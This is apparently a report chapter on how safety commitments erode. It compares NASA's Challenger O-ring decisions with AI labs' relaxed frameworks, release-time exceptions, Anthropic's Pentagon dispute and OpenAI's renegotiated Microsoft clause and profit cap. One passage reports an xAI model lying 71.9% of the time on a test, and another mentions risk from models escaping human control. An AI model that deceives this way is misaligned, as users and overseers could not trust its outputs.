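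In 1982, tests convinced managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster programme, that the backup ring might not seal once the joint flexed under pressure. They reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA required a backup in such systems, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Several of them still believed the backup would work in all but the worst cases.

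O-ring damage became common in 1984. Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and showed in the laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. NASA kept flying on this margin of about 5%. The standard had loosened from no damage to damage of up to 0.090 inches.

On a flight in April 1985, the primary O-ring in a booster's nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed. The backup ring held, but it burned too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until the problem was dealt with. He then waived it for every later flight, six times in a row before Challenger. Under NASA's 1980 definition, a constraint stayed in place until engineers had fixed the problem or had sufficient grounds to believe it would not happen on the next flight. Mulloy told the Commission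 that the constraint required him to check whether the latest damage was within NASA's experience. On that reading, every flight that returned with damage made the next one easier to approve, because it widened the range of damage NASA had seen.

The warnings also became weaker as they moved up the organisation. After a cold launch in January 1985, Thiokol noted in an 18-page analysis that low temperatures made leaks past the main O-ring more likely. The one-page version that went to NASA headquarters did not mention temperature. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the file on the O-rings, although engineers were still looking for a solution. When the Commission's chairman asked the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed. Mulloy called that entry an error, but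 because of it the last flight review had no open launch constraint to discuss.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January the forecast for the next morning was below freezing. The coldest earlier launch was in January 1985, when the rings were at 53°F and gas got past a main ring between two segments for the first time. Thiokol had since tested rings by squeezing them between metal plates and pulling the plates apart. At 100°F the rubber sprang back fast enough to stay in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

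That evening Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone that they would not recommend a launch below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was creating a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that the shuttle might have to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol then recommended launching.

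Lund told the Commission that the usual roles had switched. Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that a booster was ready, but that night its managers thought they had to prove it would fail, and they could not.

The link between cold and ring damage was less clear at the time than it looks in hindsight, because the managers considered only the flights with damaged rings, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. The Commission also included the undamaged flights, and found that rings had been damaged on all 4 flights at 63°F or below but on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. If damage had been unrelated to temperature, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300.

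Those figures cover the field joints, which crews assembled at the launch site and which include the one that failed. Adding the nozzle joints from the Commission's flight-by-flight table raises the number of damaged warm flights to 10 out of 20, and the probability that chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong to about one in 11. The effect of cold therefore stood out only if an engineer separated the two kinds of joint and counted the flights without damage, which nobody did before the launch. The air temperature at liftoff was 36°F, and the Commission estimated that the coldest part of the failed joint was at about 28°F.

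### Following rules that had moved

The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk, apparently because they had got away with it before. The physicist Richard Feynman, a Commission member, compared their decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan began with much the same view. She recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that she was looking for an organisation that had broken its own rules, and expected to find "amoral, calculating managers". But in the National Archives she found that NASA had a clear decision-making procedure and had consistently followed it.

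In Vaughan's account of the Commission's hearings, quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a page by an aviation safety consultancy, the members misunderstood the word "waiver". They took waiving a requirement to mean recklessly setting it aside, but at NASA a waiver was a formal process. Vaughan concluded that what she had taken for violations were "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules". Mulloy's testimony supports her, as he said that the launch had violated no criterion and had needed no waiver, and he still thought so after the accident.

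Vaughan's finding fits the slow acceptance of damage better than it fits every step along the way. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the managers above it, but those managers never heard about this one.

Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, argued that regulators who rely on punishment assume that managers weigh the penalty against the gain before they break a rule. She cited a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only 2 of which involved careful weighing of that kind. The rough condition S + R + qF ≥ C rests on the same assumption, since it describes a lab that knows it is about to break its promise. If Vaughan is right, a penalty is a weaker safeguard than this condition implies, because people who think they are complying will not weigh the forfeit. A large forfeit might still help indirectly,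 if it leads a company to employ someone to watch for breaches.

When a rule is openly repealed, outsiders at least know when to object. NASA never made a single decision to accept burned seals, so opponents had no single decision to contest. Even knowing about the problem may not prevent it. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry after insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Vaughan worked on the investigation, and its findings echoed those on Challenger.

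### Measuring safety against rivals

Several AI labs have written policies under which their safety standards could drift with those of their competitors. The policies rely on marginal risk, the amount a model adds to the danger that already exists. Measuring this makes sense against a fixed baseline, such as a world without AI or the models available in 2023. But Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief, that at least six of thirteen organisations with safety frameworks also referred, openly or by implication, to competitors' models as a baseline.

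The April 2025 version of OpenAI's frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with high-risk capabilities and without comparable safeguards. The 2023 version had no such provision. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

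This is a relatively careful escape clause. OpenAI published it in advance and must announce any use of it, which makes it harder to loosen safeguards unnoticed. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions, and its safeguards need only exceed those of a company that has already fallen short.

Meta's framework counts a model as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". On a literal reading, if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would count as critical, because either one would be enough to cause the catastrophe without the other. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

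The argument for such provisions is that if a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's model, a company that keeps strict safeguards spends time and money without making anyone safer. Williams and colleagues reply that the total risk stays the same only if the terrorist knows about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both. They doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely, since two models may have complementary strengths.

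The company must also judge the rival's model correctly, including safeguards it may not be able to see. Anthropic could not say with confidence whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold when it released the model, so judging a rival's model is likely to be harder.

The argument fails for other dangers even with perfect information. When a chatbot gives harmful medical advice, the damage grows with the number of people using it. The risks from models that might escape human control add up, so two models with a 1% chance each create a combined risk of almost 2%.

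Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which standards could erode. One company could suddenly drop its safeguards, and the others would quickly follow to avoid losing business. Standards could also erode through a series of changes too small for anyone to object to. Suppose six companies each make two changes a year, and each change adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Hardly anyone would delay a release over one such change, but after five years the changes would have added six percentage points to that yearly chance.

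Gradual loosening is close to what happened to NASA's idea of experience, because people end up being judged against their own past conduct. European transport regulators avoid this by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its precautions because a competitor had killed more people.

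Courts have heard a similar argument in asbestos cases. Suppose a man works in five mines, and the dust from any two is enough to kill him. Each owner can truthfully say that the man would have died even without the dust from that owner's mine, yet in some jurisdictions all five are liable. The same defense might also fail for a lab that lowered its safeguards because a rival had done so.

Williams and colleagues do not reject marginal risk as such. They accept that the comparison with competitors seems reasonable at first sight, but conclude that the practice needs much more analysis and public discussion before anyone calls it good practice. It is most defensible where the danger is deliberate misuse, the rival's model is well known and easy to obtain, and someone outside the company has checked that the rival's model is as dangerous as claimed.

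### Exceptions at the moment of release

A company can also keep the text of its policy but interpret it narrowly when a model is ready to ship. Gallagher gives three examples in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a 2026 article for the Midas Project, which campaigns for accountability at AI companies.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. By Gallagher's account, that classification should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording of the requirement was ambiguous, and that these safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It added that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, did not find the wording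 ambiguous.

The same month, Google updated its Deep Think reasoning mode, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's policy calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later that Google had done additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

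The third example is xAI, which said in August 2025 that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a standard test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test, on the grounds that the limit did not apply to coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time.

These are an advocacy group's readings of disputed texts, and one exception at each company is not enough to show a trend. Still, when OpenAI could not measure whether a model had a dangerous ability, it proceeded as if the model did not, much as Thiokol's managers, on the telephone call about Challenger, recommended a launch because they could not prove that the seals would fail.

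A reduction in testing time is visible only when releases are compared. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days to check its latest models, compared with months in the past. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

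That answer could be right, since Anthropic's automated testing later performed about as well as human testers in far less time. But a faster test can replace a slower one only if it finds the same problems. OpenAI could show this by running both on an older model and checking whether the faster test finds what GPT-4's testers took two months to find.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard by removing sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered. Eight days later, the company put ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time. Under the earlier standard, it would have had to meet that standard in full that month or delay Claude Opus 4. However, it applied the safeguards without being sure that the model required them, a caution that Thiokol's managers did not show.

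### Drift or learning?

A company that relaxes a threshold will usually say that it has learned more, and sometimes it has. The first limits on AI models were guesses about systems that nobody had built, so some were bound to be too strict. But NASA also had evidence for relaxing its standards before Challenger, since its contractor Thiokol had cut 0.125 inches out of an O-ring and found that it still sealed. A test or a technical argument is therefore not enough to show that a company relaxed a threshold because it learned more, rather than because its standards gradually slipped.

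A better clue is what people do when a prediction fails. Thiokol had calculated that no ring could lose more than 0.090 inches, and then one lost 0.171. The engineers blamed an inadequate leak check and decided to test the nozzle joints at higher pressure. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that the result should also have cast doubt on the analysis of the field joints. NASA had been using the same kind of calculation to justify flying with those joints, and it continued to do so. People who were learning would have tightened the limit on both joints until they understood what had gone wrong.

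The higher pressure probably made the damage worse. The check worked by pumping air between the rings, and the air blew holes in the protective putty, through which hot gas could reach the rubber. Nozzle joints showed damage on 12% of flights when the check used 50 pounds per square inch and on 88% when it used 200. Thiokol and NASA knew that the holes contributed to the damage but kept the higher pressure because they needed to be sure the rings sealed.

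The direction of the changes also matters, because new knowledge should sometimes make rules stricter, whereas pressure to launch or release only loosens them. Anthropic has tightened parts of its policy as well as loosening others. In September 2025 Google DeepMind removed a line that had made its adoption of safeguards depend on whether others adopted similar ones, though it kept other references to rivals. These changes are evidence against simple drift, but they are not conclusive, because a company can tighten rules that barely constrain it and relax the one that would delay a product.

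A change made days before a rule would have applied looks suspicious, but the timing is weaker evidence because people read a rule most closely, and find its mistakes, when they are about to have to follow it. The timing would matter less if the company could produce an analysis written months earlier, by people with nothing to gain from the release, that recommended the same change. Without one, outsiders have to rely on staff who, as Karnofsky said of Anthropic, had a motive to find that a model had not crossed a threshold.

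The Commission could compare damage with temperature because NASA had kept records of both, including for flights on which nothing went wrong. The equivalent for an AI lab would be a list of every release, with the tests its policy required, the tests it finished, the days allowed for testing, and any exceptions or disputed interpretations of the policy. Anthropic's page of policy updates is a start. If the full list showed that shorter tests found as much as longer ones, and that surprises led to stricter limits, the labs' explanation would be the better one. If exceptions became more frequent as models became more capable, and labs justified each by citing the one before, the pattern would look much more like the history of the O-rings.

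## Refusing military uses: Google's dropped pledge and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A promise not to build weapons leaves less to argue about than a threshold for biological weapons, since a company can dispute for months whether a model has crossed the threshold. Google made such a promise in 2018 and deleted it in 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and nine months later it was still in court over the consequences.

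### Google's list

Google had developed AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon's Project Maven. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the following month, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. On 7 June Pichai published AI principles that he called "concrete standards", according to Digital Trends.

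The principles listed applications that Google would not "design or deploy". They ruled out weapons and other technologies meant mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and anything that contravened international law and human rights. The list also covered technologies likely to cause overall harm, but Google could go ahead with those if it judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

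The line on weapons had no such exception, and no escape clause for competition. Software that sorts drone footage injures nobody by itself, though, so people could still have disagreed about whether the list covered Maven, the project that had prompted the list. Google also said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the lines on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post that did not mention the old promises, according to Fortune (2025). In the post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that the principles needed updating because the technology had evolved. They described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead in AI. Google now promises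 "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

The changes in AI since 2018 do not explain why a company should now be free to build something whose main purpose is to injure people. The argument about democracies does address this, and someone who believes it could sincerely conclude that the 2018 promise was a mistake. Google could have said so and kept a narrower limit. Instead it replaced a list of forbidden products with a description of its own review process, and only Google can judge whether its oversight is "appropriate".

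In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. That December it made Google's Gemini the first model on GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff. Google's 2018 pledge would not clearly have forbidden either, since both involve general-purpose tools. But in January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract with the department permit "any lawful use". A company that ruled out weapons, as Google did until February 2025, would have found that hard to sign.

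### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic was already a willing military supplier. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

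In autumn 2025 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction on its use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to direct weapons by itself, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

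On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and anyone working with the department, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer included the pledge to pause, took effect on the day of the meeting.

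Amodei said on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, as Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

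OpenAI says it kept similar limits. Its contracts bar mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This appears to conflict with Hegseth's order that every contract permit any lawful use, unless the department made an exception or the limits forbid little that the law allows. In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, but critics with less at stake also noted that the agreement left broad room for military use.

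### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March under two different laws. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts, and the courts disagreed.

One of the laws, Section 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin suspended that designation and the wider bans in March, and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that Anthropic did not fit the definition, and that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for criticising them in public. She thought their behaviour did not suggest any real fear of sabotage. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had considered declaring it essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the designation, an under secretary emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that the two sides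 were "very close".

The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block tasks the department considered authorized. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

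This ruling also affects other companies' safety promises. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company could keep a commitment to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to such a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The designation works against these commitments because it penalizes a company for keeping its promise, whereas a forfeit would normally penalize it for breaking one.

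On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse. Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime the Defense Department can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. In September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Other federal agencies may still use Claude.

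### The money at stake

Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million over two years. That is at most $100 million a year, or about 0.2% of the $47 billion run rate the company reached in May.

The threatened losses were much larger. Anthropic told Lin's court that if the full set of restrictions stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and that its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. A $3 billion loss, for example, would be around 6% of the May run rate, and a larger share of the run rate in February, when Anthropic had to decide.

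These are the company's own estimates, made while it was asking a court for help, although the government offered no evidence against them. Lin's injunction also prevented much of the damage. In November Anthropic still claimed to have lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report that drew on Reuters and Al Jazeera. No court has assessed that figure. In its prospectus the company warned investors that the dispute could harm its reputation however the litigation ended.

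### Why one condition held

Google's weapons pledge, Anthropic's pledge to pause and Anthropic's two military limits were formally about equally weak, because the company that made each one could drop it without anyone else's consent and without forfeiting anything. The military limits were part of a contract, but the only other party wanted them removed. Schelling's warning about renegotiation applies here, because the Americans whom the surveillance limit protected had no say in the contract.

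Cost explains part of the difference. A long pause would have affected all of Anthropic's sales, whereas the Pentagon dispute mainly threatened one group of customers. But the gap may have been small, because on the earlier assumptions a six-month pause would have cost $4.7 billion at the May run rate, not far above what Anthropic said it could lose in this dispute. Cost explains even less of Google's decision. $100 million a year is about 0.03% of the roughly $350 billion that its parent company, Alphabet, took in during 2024. If cost relative to revenue decided these cases, Google would have kept its promise. Google may have been thinking of future contracts or its relations with a new administration, neither of which would appear in that year's revenue.

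The clarity of the line mattered, but it does not fully explain the outcome. Anthropic's tests for biological weapons had been inconclusive, and even a sincere company can convince itself that it has not crossed a threshold it cannot measure. By contrast, the phrase "all lawful uses" either appears in a contract or does not, so Amodei had to answer yes or no by a fixed time. Clarity makes a retreat easier to notice but does not prevent one, since Google deleted a line on weapons that was also fairly clear.

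Anthropic's limits are also less clear than they first appear. Someone has to decide how much surveillance counts as "mass" and how much human involvement stops a weapon from being autonomous. The under secretary who handled the negotiations said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if the department phoned for permission. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because current models were not reliable enough, so a more reliable model could remove his objection. OpenAI signed an agreement while claiming to hold much the same limits, so a company can concede the contract's wording without admitting that it has given up the principle.

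Visibly breaking a pledge hurts a lab only if somebody important objects. Reporters noticed Google's deletion the same day. Anthropic's position had been in the news since January, and Amodei restated it publicly a day before the deadline, which made giving way much more embarrassing. This resembles the public bet made by Schelling's house buyer. But Lin concluded that officials had imposed the penalties because Anthropic criticised them in public. The appeals court instead attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). If Lin is right, a lab that publicises a condition to make it credible may face heavier penalties for keeping it.

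Staff pressure clearly produced Google's promise, but employees did not save it in 2025. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, although OpenAI had taken the work that Anthropic refused. Consumers offered more tangible support by downloading Claude, which rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days. Business customers were more nervous. Anthropic could not have known how the public would react, so the downloads are better evidence of what the next company might expect than of why Amodei refused.

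The remaining explanation is conviction. Anthropic said that giving up the two limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it, and it accepted a serious financial risk to keep them. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which suggests he was not simply trying to keep the contract on better terms.

But Anthropic had just told the public that restraint by one company achieves little if its rivals carry on. The same argument applied to its dispute with the Pentagon, since Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and one of them announced a deal within hours. The reasoning in Anthropic's new safety policy, applied consistently, would have given it a good excuse to sign.

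The most likely explanation is that refusing a customer affects a company differently from pausing development. A lab that turns down military work can keep training models, selling them to everyone else and competing for the lead, while a lab that pauses may lose its place among the leaders, which was Anthropic's stated worry in the new policy. Anthropic was prepared to lose money over a principle, but would no longer promise to pause if that meant falling behind. People can also feel more responsible for what their own product does than for a danger that several companies contribute to, though outsiders cannot measure how much that influenced Amodei.

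Timing also complicates the comparison, because Anthropic kept its military limits after receiving a demand to drop them but withdrew its pledge to pause before it had to act on it. If a model had clearly crossed a threshold that week, with reporters watching and a deadline approaching, Anthropic might have kept that pledge too. Google never publicly faced an ultimatum over its list. The two companies also acted a year apart and under different political pressure, so comparing them cannot show which of these factors was decisive.

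Anthropic's refusal may also end in a settlement. Lin thought the government would plausibly have made a quiet deal after punishing the company in public, and officials were still discussing Anthropic's Mythos model with the company in April. If the two sides agree, outsiders will need to see the contract's definitions of surveillance and autonomous weapons to know whether the limits survived. Compliance would be even harder to check, because Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude and has no technical means to enforce its terms.

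## OpenAI's profit cap, Charter and Microsoft contract: promises the parties could rewrite

Anthropic kept its two military limits although the Pentagon, the other party to the contract, wanted them removed. A contract term is more likely to be dropped when both parties would be better off without it, because they can agree to delete it without either breaking its word. Between 2018 and 2023 OpenAI limited its investors' profits and Microsoft's rights to its technology, pledged computing power to safety research, and said it would step aside for a safer rival. By late 2026 the limits on investors and Microsoft were gone, the safety researchers had reportedly never received the computing power, and OpenAI had stopped mentioning the promise to step aside.

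### When both signatories want a change

*Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (1990), by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, shows how renegotiation weakens a contract. An owner who cannot watch a manager work pays by results. Suppose the bonus is $100,000 and hard work gives the manager an 80% chance of earning it. The manager dislikes risk and, once the work is done but before the result is known, would accept a certain $70,000 instead. The owner expects to pay $80,000 on average and no longer needs to encourage effort, so a fixed payment of $75,000 suits them both. But a manager who expects this deal has little reason to work hard, because the payment will come either way. In the model, if the two can renegotiate after the work is done, no contract makes the manager certain to work hard.

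In *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (1988), Mathias Dewatripont had studied the related question of whether a firm can sign a contract with one party to convince another. A firm might, for example, sign an agreement with its union that makes cutting production expensive, so that a potential competitor expects it to keep production high and stays away. If the competitor enters anyway, the firm and the union may both prefer to cancel the agreement, and the competitor can foresee that. A contract is renegotiation-proof if the people who signed it would never later agree on a different one. Dewatripont found that the contract can still keep some of its effect if the firm knows things the union does not, because the union will then be suspicious of any offer to change it.

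When two companies sign a term meant to protect the public, the public has no decision to make comparable to the competitor's choice of whether to enter. The term lasts only as long as one of the companies wants to keep it and has the power to do so.

### Microsoft's rights after AGI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control, and that July it accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, compared the deal with the nonprofit's original goal of working "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

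OpenAI said at the time that it needed a lot of capital for computing power and would raise some of it by licensing its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. It defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Once OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end, so the most powerful systems would stay with a company controlled by a nonprofit. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced how the clause changed after that.

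| Date | Who decides that AGI has arrived | What Microsoft then loses |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI alone | Its commercial rights to the technology |
| 2023, as reported | AGI arrives only when OpenAI's systems can earn about $100 billion in profit | The same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to confirmation by an independent expert panel | Exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and any remaining rights to research methods, but not its rights to models and products, which run through 2032 |
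| April 2026 | No longer relevant to the terms the companies announced | Nothing they announced |

*The Information* reported in December 2024 on documents containing the 2023 definition of AGI. The $100 billion in that definition was the most that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive, so Microsoft would lose its rights only when OpenAI could pay those investors in full. A system could be extremely dangerous, or do most human work, long before it earned that much.

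The power to declare AGI was also valuable to OpenAI as a bargaining tool. Fortune (2025) described it as a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights, and noted that Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration. Microsoft therefore had a reason to offer OpenAI something in return for removing the term.

An example with invented numbers shows why such a term tends to disappear. Suppose Microsoft would pay up to $20 billion to remove it, OpenAI values keeping it at $5 billion, and everyone else would lose $100 billion in safety and shared benefits without it. At any price between $5 billion and $20 billion, both companies gain, by $15 billion in total. Everyone else loses far more but has no way to make an offer. A nonprofit that fully counted the public's loss would refuse to sell, which was the reason for putting a nonprofit in charge. The protection therefore depends on whether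 the nonprofit would still refuse when it needs the money.

In October 2025, OpenAI needed a great deal of money and was trying to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company, which required Microsoft's approval. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, it would have lost as much as $10 billion unless it finished by New Year's Eve. In the deal that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, Microsoft supported the restructuring and received a stake worth about $135 billion. Microsoft's rights now extended to models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase the announcement did not explain. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

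The October deal improved the contract by giving an outside panel the decision on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. A company that decides alone can declare AGI to escape a contract, or avoid declaring it to please a partner, and a panel makes both harder. But the deal also reduced what depended on that decision, and the arrangement lasted only six months. On 27 February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. On 27 April they announced that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total limit and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took those words to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Verge reached the same conclusion.

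When the companies amended their contract again in April, Amazon was planning to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute Amazon's arrangement with OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). The amendment let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, and in exchange stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned by reselling them. The companies had now revised their contract at least three times since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026).

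OpenAI (2026) said that the rapid pace of innovation required the partnership to evolve, and that the new terms offered simplicity, flexibility and certainty. Wanting certainty is reasonable, because two companies that have tied billions of dollars to an event nobody can define precisely could easily end up in court. But a fixed date gives the same certainty whether it favours Microsoft or the public. The companies could have ended Microsoft's rights in 2028, for example, but they kept them through 2032, whatever OpenAI builds before then.

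The public may not have lost much in practice. OpenAI had never declared AGI, and the reported profit test would have delayed any declaration for years. The 2025 and 2026 announcements are summaries of contracts that the companies have not published, so the full text could still give the panel some role. But the only two parties with power over the term had agreed to stop relying on it. Removing it would have been much harder if that had also required the consent of someone who gained nothing from the deal.

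### The cap on investors' returns

The investors who funded OpenAI's new subsidiary in 2019 accepted a limit on their returns, which OpenAI (2019) set at 100 times the investment for the first round. Anything above the limits would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI said it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years, and that no existing legal structure let it raise that much while still putting its mission first.

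The cap also had a safety purpose. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explained that without a cap the company might try "to capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine, quoted by Willison, imagined OpenAI's board handing the wailing investors a cheque for their capped return, saying goodbye and going back to working for humanity.

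The cap came with several protections. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake, and those members could not vote where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor signed an agreement that the company's duty to its mission came before their returns. But OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor, and it reserved the right to "update our implementation as the world changes". The public could not see the individual caps. The post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". In 2023 *The Economist* reported a rule change that would let the original cap rise over time.

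New investors then made removing the profit cap a condition of their money. The $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in late 2024 would become debt unless it moved to a structure without caps, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, an article by a scholar of nonprofit governance. Some investors could have accepted a cap. In August 2024, while OpenAI was negotiating with large technology companies, Fortune (2024) suggested that some of them cared less about profit than about staying close to OpenAI's technology.

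That condition was itself a commitment device, and it worked against the cap. OpenAI had staked nothing on keeping the cap, but now it would have to repay $6.6 billion if the cap stayed. The existing investors had no reason to defend a limit on their own returns. That left only the nonprofit's board to defend it, and doing so would have made OpenAI much poorer.

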